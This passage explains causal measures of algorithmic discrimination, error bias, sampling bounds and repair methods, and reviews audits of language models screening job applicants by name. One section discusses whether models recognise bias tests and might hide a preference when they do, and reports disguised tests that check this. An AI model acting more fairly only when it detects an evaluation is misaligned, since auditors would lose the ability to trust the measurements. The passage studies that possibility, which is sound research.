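Suppose Mara's bank trains a classifier on its past decisions and uses it for new applications. The classifier is a function h that takes an applicant's group and other attributes and returns a predicted label. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues applied the interventional difference to classifiers by replacing the causal model's equation for the loan, l = f_L(c, z, u_L), with l = h(c, z) and leaving the other equations unchanged. The 2022 paper *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* uses Pearl's term "soft intervention" for such a replacement, because the variable gets a new function instead of a fixed value.

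At Mara's bank, most applicants with high incomes get a loan and most applicants with low incomes do not, whichever group they belong to. A classifier that predicts the more common decision for each income level will therefore approve everyone with a high income and nobody else. Under do(c+), 60% of applicants have high incomes, and under do(c-), 40% do, so the classifier's interventional difference is 0.2. The bank's difference was also 0.2, but half of that was a direct effect, and the classifier has none.

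Replacing the loan equation adds no parent for C and no dependence between background factors. So if the original model was Markovian and C had no parent, the classifier's interventional difference equals the gap between its positive rates in the two groups. Later research on demographic parity examines the same gap, usually without interpreting it causally.

### Four quantities

The bank would like to know how the classifier will treat future applicants, but it has only a sample of past ones. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four quantities:

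| Quantity | Labels | People | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | Past decisions | Population | DE_M |
| Recorded gap | Past decisions | Training data | DE_D |
| Predicted gap | Predictions | Training data | DE_Dh |
| Deployed difference | Predictions | Population | DE_Mh |

The bank can calculate the recorded gap and the predicted gap exactly. The two differ because the classifier does not reproduce every past decision. The predicted gap also differs from the deployed difference because the training data are a sample.

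### Error bias

A false positive is someone the bank refused but the classifier would approve, and a false negative is the reverse. The relation between the recorded and predicted gaps follows from counting them:

1. In the majority, the predicted approvals are the recorded approvals, plus the false positives, minus the false negatives.
2. Dividing by the size of the majority gives: predicted rate = recorded rate + FP+ - FN+. Here FP+ and FN+ are the false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole majority.
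3. The same calculation for the minority gives: predicted rate = recorded rate + FP- - FN-.
4. Subtracting the minority's equation from the majority's gives: predicted gap - recorded gap = (FP+ - FN+) - (FP- - FN-).

Zhang and colleagues call the right-hand side the error bias. The identity holds for any classifier and any data set, and it needs no causal assumptions.

Suppose the recorded gap in the training data is 0. False positives make up 6% of the majority and 2% of the minority, and false negatives make up 2% of the majority and 5% of the minority. The error bias is (0.06 - 0.02) - (0.02 - 0.05) = 0.07, so the predicted gap is also 0.07.

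The shares in this formula are fractions of the whole group, whereas the usual error rates are fractions of the people with a given label. The false positive rate, for example, is normally the share of people with a negative label who get a positive prediction. Suppose the bank approved 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority, and the classifier reverses 10% of the approvals and 10% of the refusals in each group. The usual error rates are then 10% in both groups, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds with respect to the recorded decisions. But the error bias is (0.04 - 0.06) - (0.08 - 0.02) = -0.08, which shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.32.

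Error rates can also differ between groups when the gap barely changes. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) uses a related measure of how much predictions exaggerate patterns in the data. On the COMPAS scores for reoffending, that measure was close to 0 at almost every risk threshold, although the false positive rates of the two racial groups differed widely.

"Error" here means only disagreement with the past decision. If the bank wrongly refused Mara because of her religion, a classifier's approval of her counts as a false positive. A classifier with no errors would have an error bias of 0 and reproduce all the recorded discrimination.

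Even the most accurate possible classifier can have a large error bias. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that used to hire 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. If gender is the only information available, the most accurate classifier predicts the more common outcome for each gender, so it hires every man and no woman, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. 49% of the men are false positives and 49% of the women are false negatives, so the error bias in the identity is 0.98.

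Plečko and Bareinboim split such a gap into the part that comes from the original outcomes and the part that comes from rounding probabilities to yes or no. They then divide each part into direct, indirect and spurious effects, a step missing from the 2018 analysis. In COMPAS data, they found no significant direct effect of race on actual reoffending but a significant one on the predictions, partly due to rounding. They argue that a court or regulator that permits an influence, such as that of prior offences, should also say whether rounding may amplify it.

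### How far a sample can mislead

The second source of error is sampling. Zhang and colleagues begin with the past decisions. Let n+ and n- be the numbers of majority and minority applicants in the data, and n the total. The probability that the recorded gap is within t of the true difference is at least

1 - 4 exp(-(n+ n- / n) t²)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent observations is far from its expected value. If the estimated gap is off by more than t, at least one group's approval rate must be off by more than its share of t. Adding the two groups' probabilities of such an error gives the bound.

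With t = 0.05 and groups of equal size, the bound gives:

| Records | 4 exp(-(n+ n- / n) t²) | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.93 | None |
| 2,000 | 1.15 | None |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | Over 99% |

For 500 and 2,000 records, the formula's lower bound on the probability is negative and therefore uninformative. The usual normal approximation puts the chance of being within 0.05 at no less than about 74% for 500 records and 97% for 2,000. Unequal groups weaken the formula's guarantee, which falls from over 99% to 58% if only 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to the minority.

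The freely available first version of the paper has a different formula, with √(8π/n) in place of the 4 and an exponential that decays faster. That formula cannot be right, because with n = 10,000 and t = 0 it implies about a 95% chance that the gap in the sample exactly equals the gap in the population.

The first version also applied its formula directly to the trained classifier, an error the final version corrects. Hoeffding's inequality needs independent observations, but the classifier's predictions on the training data are not independent, because training used all of those data to choose it. A classifier might have a small gap on these records by luck, and a bank that searched for a small gap would be especially likely to find such a classifier.

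Zhang and colleagues multiply the 4 in the bound by |H|², where |H| is the number of candidate classifiers, so that the bound covers every classifier that training might have chosen. With 10,000 records, equal groups and t = 0.05, the guarantee disappears once there are more than 11 candidates. Their method of proof seems to require only a factor of |H|, which would raise the limit to 129.

Both limits are far smaller than a realistic set of classifiers. With ten yes-or-no attributes there are 1,024 possible applicants, and a decision tree of unlimited depth can label each of them either way, so there are 2^1,024 candidate classifiers. Even with the smaller factor, the bound would be uninformative until the bank had more than 1.1 million records. For infinite sets, Zhang and colleagues use the VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a set of classifiers can label data.

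A simpler solution is to measure the gap on records not used in training. The classifier is then fixed before anyone looks at those records, so the original bound applies without |H|. The records do not need to include past decisions, because the deployed difference depends only on groups and predictions. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore trains a classifier on labelled data and then reduces the gap using separate, unlabelled data, while protecting the privacy of people in both data sets.

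Other researchers have since studied how well small gaps carry over to new data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) reports that a classifier that meets a parity requirement on its training data does not quite meet it on new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found that neural networks trained on COMPAS data also had a larger gap on new data than on the training data, particularly when there were few records. Some training methods meant to reduce the gap doubled this discrepancy compared with ordinary training.

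Laakom and colleagues also prove bounds that depend on how much the trained model reveals about the groups and attributes of the people in its training data, rather than on the number of candidates. These bounds are tightest when the groups are equal in size, which suggested taking half of each training batch from each group. With 2,500 training records from COMPAS, this change reduced the gap between men and women on new data from 0.098 to 0.008 for one method, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for another.

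A bank may also retrain its model repeatedly on the same records and keep the version that looks best. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026) prove in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* that a small gap carries over to the population in this case if the groups are large enough and all the updates together reveal little about the training records. Limiting only what the model reveals about people's groups would not be enough, because the predictions also depend on the other attributes.

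### Repairing the labels, then the classifier

Many methods for preventing discrimination edit the training data until the recorded gap is 0 and then train a classifier as usual. The error bias shows why this can fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a repair in two phases, with τ as the largest acceptable gap:

1. If the recorded gap plus the error bias is already within τ of 0, do nothing. Otherwise, change some labels in the training data until the recorded gap is within τ.
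2. Train a new classifier on the relabelled data. If the new recorded gap plus the new error bias is still outside τ, adjust the classifier's predictions.

The second phase uses a simple algorithm called RandomFlip, which reverses a randomly chosen fraction of predictions in each group. In the example with an error bias of 0.07, suppose the bank had approved half of each group. The classifier then approves 54% of the majority and 47% of the minority. With τ = 0.05, RandomFlip must reduce each group's net error to 2.5 percentage points. It could turn 2.8% of the majority's approvals into refusals and 0.9% of the minority's refusals into approvals, which would give approval rates of 52.5% and 47.5%. Reversing 7.4% and 5.7% instead would close the gap completely.

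RandomFlip was meant for testing the theory, and a bank would have trouble defending it because two applicants with identical files could get different decisions by chance. That chance also depends on their group, so RandomFlip treats people differently because of a protected attribute. At Mara's bank, RandomFlip would offset the indirect effect of income with a direct effect against the majority. The total effect could then be 0 even though direct discrimination had increased.

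### Why change only the labels?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the first phase may change only the label. Suppose Mara's bank instead edits the incomes in its training data until half of each group has a high income. A classifier that approves everyone with a high income then has no gap in approval rates on the edited data. But new applicants arrive with their real incomes, which are high for 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority, so the difference after deployment is still 0.2.

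Relabelling avoids this mismatch because new applicants have no labels yet. In the causal model, relabelling changes only the equation for L, and the classifier replaces that equation anyway. The model of the classifier's predictions is therefore the same whether one starts from the original or the relabelled data.

This argument shows that changing only the labels is sufficient for the guarantee, but not that every other method must fail. A bank could edit new applications in the same way as the old ones, as Calmon, Wei and colleagues had already proposed in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017). Their method learns a random transformation of the data that reduces the gap while limiting how much any one person's record changes, then applies it to new cases before they reach the classifier. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) makes the general point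 that if the transformed attributes are independent of group, so are the predictions of any model that uses only those attributes.

The transformation raises a legal problem similar to RandomFlip's, since it depends on each new applicant's group. Calmon and colleagues concede that a model that uses the protected attribute may count as disparate treatment, even if its purpose is to reduce disparate impact. Researchers have also not settled on relabelling as the standard method. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), current methods change protected attributes, other attributes or labels, or give some records more weight.

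### The experiment on simulated census data

Nobody knows the true difference in a real population, so Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated one. They fitted a causal model to the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute and income as the label, and treated the model as the truth. To have enough data for each combination of values, they reduced all 11 attributes to two values each. The difference in this model was 0.13, about seven times the 0.018 that the paper's first version found with the same data set, so the value treated as true depends heavily on how the researchers build the model.

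They drew 100 training sets of each size from the model and set τ at 0.05. Without any repair, decision trees trained on 2,000 records had an average deployed difference of 0.130, almost exactly the true difference. For the repair, they relabelled the data with a method called Massaging, trained a decision tree and then applied RandomFlip. For comparison, they used Disparate Impact Removal, which edits the attributes other than the label, and applied RandomFlip to its classifiers too. The averages were:

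| Records | Relabelling: gap in edited data | Relabelling: deployed difference before RandomFlip | Relabelling: deployed difference after RandomFlip | Editing other attributes: gap in edited data | Editing other attributes: deployed difference after RandomFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.107 |

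With 2,000 records, relabelling almost eliminated the gap in the data but only halved the deployed difference. More data hardly helped, which suggests that the remaining 0.06 or so came from error bias rather than sampling. RandomFlip then brought the average well below the threshold. Editing the other attributes left a deployed difference of 0.095 even after RandomFlip, as expected from the argument about mismatched data.

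Individual classifiers vary considerably around these averages. For the repaired classifiers at 2,000 records, the variance Zhang and colleagues report corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.023. The threshold is only about one and a half standard deviations above the mean of 0.016, so some of the 100 classifiers probably still exceeded it.

The comparison with Disparate Impact Removal is also limited in scope, because the new cases kept their original attributes and the experiment therefore does not test methods that also transform the attributes of new cases. The reported results do not include how much the repair reduced accuracy. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that both phases make the data or the predictions less useful.

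### Adjusting classifiers on real data

More recent tests of the second phase use real data and better algorithms than random flipping. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a tool that sets a separate cut-off for each group after training, using eight evaluations in areas such as lending, health care and criminal justice. Newer census data replaced the Adult dataset. The tool reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the initial gap was above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was below 0.05.

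The five failures with large initial gaps seem to result from measurement problems or overfitting. Each became an improvement when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data not used to train the classifier. The counts are small, and two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. Still, the harm to classifiers with small gaps supports checking first whether a repair is needed, as the two-phase method does.

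Even a successful repair may not last. The deployed difference assumes that every equation except the one for the label stays the same, but applicants' circumstances change. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. If half of each group would repay, it approves 50% of each. Suppose a factory that employs many minority workers then closes, and only 40% of the minority would now repay. The same classifier now approves 44% of them, which creates a gap of 0.06 between the groups.

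*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when the share of people with a positive outcome changes within a group, a useful classifier cannot have equal approval rates across groups both before and after the change, except in special cases. Equalized odds still holds after such a change, as in the factory example. The paper's remedy is to estimate the new shares from unlabelled applications and choose new cut-offs.

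Someone has to notice the change before making that correction. Narla proposes a monitor that adds up how far the gap exceeds 0.1 in successive batches of decisions and raises an alarm when the total is large enough. It could catch a drift too slow to show up in any single batch, but so far it has been tested only on a simulated drift.

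## Testing a system by changing the group it sees

A bank can submit the same application to its classifier twice, once with the applicant's group recorded as c+ and once as c-, and compare the answers. It cannot do this with a loan officer, who might remember the first file. For n real applications with attributes z_1 to z_n, the average difference is:

flip-test average = (1/n) Σ_i [h(c+, z_i) - h(c-, z_i)]

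This is a direct effect, because income and everything else in the file stay the same. If the bank uses only minority applicants' files and C has no parent, the average equals the natural direct effect from c- to c+, since each file lists the income the applicant has as a minority member. Majority applicants' files give the direct effect with c+ as the starting point, and a mixture of files gives a weighted average of the two.

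The test needs no causal graph because the tester changes the input directly, so it doesn't matter what caused the applicant's group or income, or whether they share a cause. Measuring the total effect also requires knowing how income would change with group, but a file contains only the applicant's actual income. At Mara's bank, the classifier that approves exactly the applicants with a high income never changes its decision when only the group changes, so its flip-test average is 0, although its interventional difference is 0.2.

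### Averages and flips

Let b be the share of files that the classifier approves only when the recorded group is c+, and d the share it approves only when the recorded group is c-. The flip-test average is b - d, and the share of files whose label flips is b + d. If b is 10% and d is 8%, the average is 2 percentage points, but 18% of the labels depend on the recorded group.

For past decisions, the two interventional approval rates only set limits on b and d. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same file, the bank can count b and d. It does this by changing the group in each file and comparing the two labels, which captures only the group's direct influence.

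In *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, Zhang and Sun (2022) call the flip share the "causal discrimination score". For a neural network trained on the Adult data, the flip share for sex was 0.103, while the gap between men's and women's predicted rates was 0.249. For a network trained on German credit records, the flip share was 0.078 and the gap was 0.031. The flip share can therefore be smaller or larger than the observed gap.

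The Adult figure is also less reliable because changing only the sex column turns some records into female "husbands". The training data can hardly have included such records, so the network's predictions for them are poor evidence of how it classifies real women.

Some systems, including many language models, can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a system approves a file with probability p+ when the group is c+ and p- when it is c-. The expected difference is p+ - p-, but the chance that two independent answers, one for each group, differ is p+(1 - p-) + p-(1 - p+). If both probabilities are 0.95, group has no influence, yet 9.5% of pairs will differ. Random variation therefore adds to the flip share, even though it cancels out of the average difference.

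Testers therefore need a baseline for the flip share, which they can get by submitting the same file twice unchanged. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite measurements in which a clinical agent took a different action in 8.7% of such repeats. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

### Names on résumés

The flip test adapts an older method for testing people, the correspondence study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent four per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly chose one résumé to get a name common among Black Americans and gave the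 other a name common among white Americans.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The ratio is 1.5, and the difference is 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 4.7 if callbacks are independent.

Because the names were assigned at random, the name and the callback have no common causes. The two sets of résumés were nearly identical on average, with 72% of each listing a college degree and mean experience of 7.86 and 7.83 years. More importantly, random assignment also balances traits the researchers did not record. In ordinary hiring data, an employer may have seen something about the applicants that the researcher cannot. Here the name has no parent, so the observed gap between names equals the interventional difference for names.

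That is narrower than the interventional difference for race, because a name assigned to a finished résumé cannot affect anyone's schooling or experience.

The average also depends on which résumés the researchers send. The gap was 2.3 points among the weaker résumés and 4.1 among the stronger ones, although the two gaps could easily differ by that much by chance in this sample.

In human decisions, an average can hide opposite effects. In a larger study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent over 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of this gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points.

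### Fourteen language models as recruiters

In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face claims that its algorithms discriminate by race, sex and age. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) mentions the case as a reason to test language models in the same role. The researchers took 6,006 real American job postings and made four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. The researchers gave all 24,024 pairs to each of 14 models, one profile at a time, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

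In the table, a positive gap favours white-sounding names. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of pairs in which the two profiles got different answers.

| Model | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | -0.14 (-0.48 to 0.21) | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | -0.16 (-0.61 to 0.27) | 11.7% |
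| Llama-3.3-70B | -0.16 (-0.40 to 0.07) | 3.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | -0.35 (-0.73 to 0.02) | 9.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | -0.37 (-0.73 to -0.01) | 8.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | -0.40 (-0.75 to -0.07) | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | -0.61 (-0.87 to -0.35) | 3.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | -0.67 (-0.87 to -0.47) | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | -0.70 (-0.94 to -0.44) | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | -1.04 (-1.42 to -0.66) | 9.2% |
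| Qwen3.5-397B | -1.04 (-1.32 to -0.73) | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | -1.60 (-1.91 to -1.29) | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -3.01 (-3.50 to -2.51) | 15.2% |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names. Its gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points in the study of 108 companies, but it approved 91% of profiles, whereas the companies contacted 24% of applicants. Because it rejected so few profiles, the gap means it rejected those with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often than those with white-sounding names.

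Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black-sounding names, and seven of those gaps remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. For sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training after 2023 explain it. The later results are broad, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from the earlier generation, so the reversal could partly reflect a peculiarity of that model.

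GPT-5.4-mini's average difference is close to zero, yet its answers differed in 7.4% of pairs. Only the white-sounding name got a yes in 871 pairs, and only the Black-sounding name did in 904. Race did not necessarily decide all of these cases, because the two profiles in a pair also carried different individual names, and replacing one white-sounding name with another might have changed some of the same answers. The audit didn't make that comparison, so it can't separate the influence of race from that of particular names.

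Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group for this reason. They varied patients' race and sex in descriptions of people in pain, using 24 configurations of 17 models that included GPT-4.1 mini, gpt-oss, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The estimates for pain severity were precise enough to exclude a difference of one point on a ten-point scale. Those for opioid prescriptions were much less precise, and the researchers' smaller first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

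### A preregistered replication

An earlier benchmark on charitable aid suggested that question format could reverse whether models favour or penalise minority applicants. Models favoured these applicants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They specified their main test before collecting data and sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

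The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. Using these three formats in three domains, with four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each with white applicants, and women with men), gave 36 planned contrasts. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal did not appear.

In hiring, Black-sounding names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white-sounding ones (interval 0.002 to 0.092). They were shortlisted 0.2 percentage points less often (interval 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher). This is compatible with the one-point preference for Black-sounding names that Gao and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-397B, since a one-point shift in one of five models moves the five-model average by only 0.2.

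An applicant's place in the list had a clearer effect. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. But the interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the evidence supports "about as large" rather than "larger", which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

Vohra and Ravikiran also report a mistake of their own. When they reworded the instructions, Black-sounding names appeared to lose about 0.3 rating points, but their schedule had assigned those names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had an average rating of 2.96, against 3.39 for the applications with white-sounding names. The effect disappeared when they distributed the names evenly.

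### Models that recognise a test

A model might treat applicants more evenly when a request looks like a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When four candidates' applications differed only in name, the models described 89% of the requests as tests of fairness or bias and ranked the candidates equal every time.

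Equal ranks in such a comparison provide no evidence for or against a preference, because the instructions allowed ties and a tie is a sensible answer for identical applications. The models may have hidden a preference once they recognised the test, but they also gave equal ranks whenever four candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they described 89% of those requests as bias tests too.

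The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates applications of different quality and balancing names across them. The models then volunteered "bias test" as the purpose of only 2% of requests. When given a list of possible purposes, they picked fairness for 70% of requests, but also for 74% of requests that contained no demographic contrast, so the list seems to have prompted the answer. They never volunteered "bias test" for single applications, the format Gao and colleagues used. A model's later answer is only indirect evidence of what influenced its decision, but models seem much less likely to recognise a test that presents one application at a time.

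### What else a name conveys

Names used to signal race also carry information about class and age. In Massachusetts birth records, 92% of girls with the white-sounding names in the 2004 study had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of girls with the Black-sounding names, so employers might have been reacting to class.

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether names given by less educated mothers got fewer callbacks within each combination of race and sex. In all four groups, these names tended to get more callbacks, though none of the correlations was significant. Aisha got callbacks 2.2% of the time and Ebony 9.6%, although mothers of Aishas had more schooling on average. This is some evidence against the explanation that employers were responding to class rather than race, but each correlation is based on about nine names, and employers could still have assumed that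 all applicants with Black-sounding names came from poorer backgrounds.

Language models can associate names with class without acting on the association. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested surnames associated with the Chilean elite on eight models: Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5 and the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4. When forced to guess, seven of the eight assigned significantly more probability to a high-status education for elite surnames than for common ones. But on matched applications, five models' scores for elite and common surnames differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three models showed no consistent preference for elite surnames. This weakens the class explanation for these models' decisions, though American first names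 could have a different effect.

First names can suggest an applicant's age because they go in and out of fashion. Yu and colleagues drew the first names for their constructed résumés from American records of names by sex and year of birth. A tester who replaces a name popular in the 1970s with one popular in the 1990s may change the applicant's apparent age along with their race.

A signal can also be too weak for a model to recognise the group in one of the versions, which makes a small difference between them hard to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), applications indicated race through a name and a list of affiliations. When asked to identify the applicant's group, four models recognised the intended one at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American versions and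 8% for white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

### Changing more than the name

Keita and colleagues tested how a fuller set of cues than names alone affects salary estimates. They added these cues to 2,484 anonymous résumés, making 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral each estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions than for the female ones, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

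Work history, education and skills were the same in every version, but the descriptions were not. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The researchers therefore took 300 résumés and varied the wording separately from the header, which contains the name, title and pronouns. These are the effects for four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, as percentages of the average estimate for the female versions:

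| Model | Male header, same wording | Male-coded wording, same header | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | -0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |

In the senior role, the header had a significant effect only for Llama, but the wording mattered for all four models. The first column shows a direct effect, the kind a flip test measures. Whether the second column belongs in a measure of discrimination depends on why men's and women's résumés would differ in wording. If gender shapes how people describe themselves, the wording is a mediator, and gender has an indirect effect through it. The researchers chose the wording to match stereotypes, so the combined figure does not estimate the total effect in any real population.

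The separation also helps reconcile two findings about GPT-4o-mini. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points, while Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries for men. With the wording held fixed, the estimated advantage for men disappears.

To measure indirect effects, a tester needs résumés whose contents vary with group as they do in the population. Yu and colleagues built such a set, using American statistics to make education, experience, names and addresses depend on race and sex. They then split the total effect on a model's score into a direct effect, an effect through qualifications, and an effect through names and addresses. Unlike the flip test, their method requires a causal graph and a judgement about which mediators count as qualifications.

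They scored text résumés with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and résumé images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and protected attribute, 53 had significant effects both through qualifications and through names or addresses. In 6, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled, leaving a total effect indistinguishable from zero.

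The "direct" effects should be read cautiously because some may be indirect. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé had no photograph and did not state the applicant's race or sex. In those cases, a model can infer the group only from the résumé's contents, mainly the name, and they define an influence through the name as indirect. The effect probably appeared because they merged rare categories to make estimation stable, so names in the same broad group could still carry different information about race and sex. Attaching a photograph, which gives the model another way to detect the group, noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.
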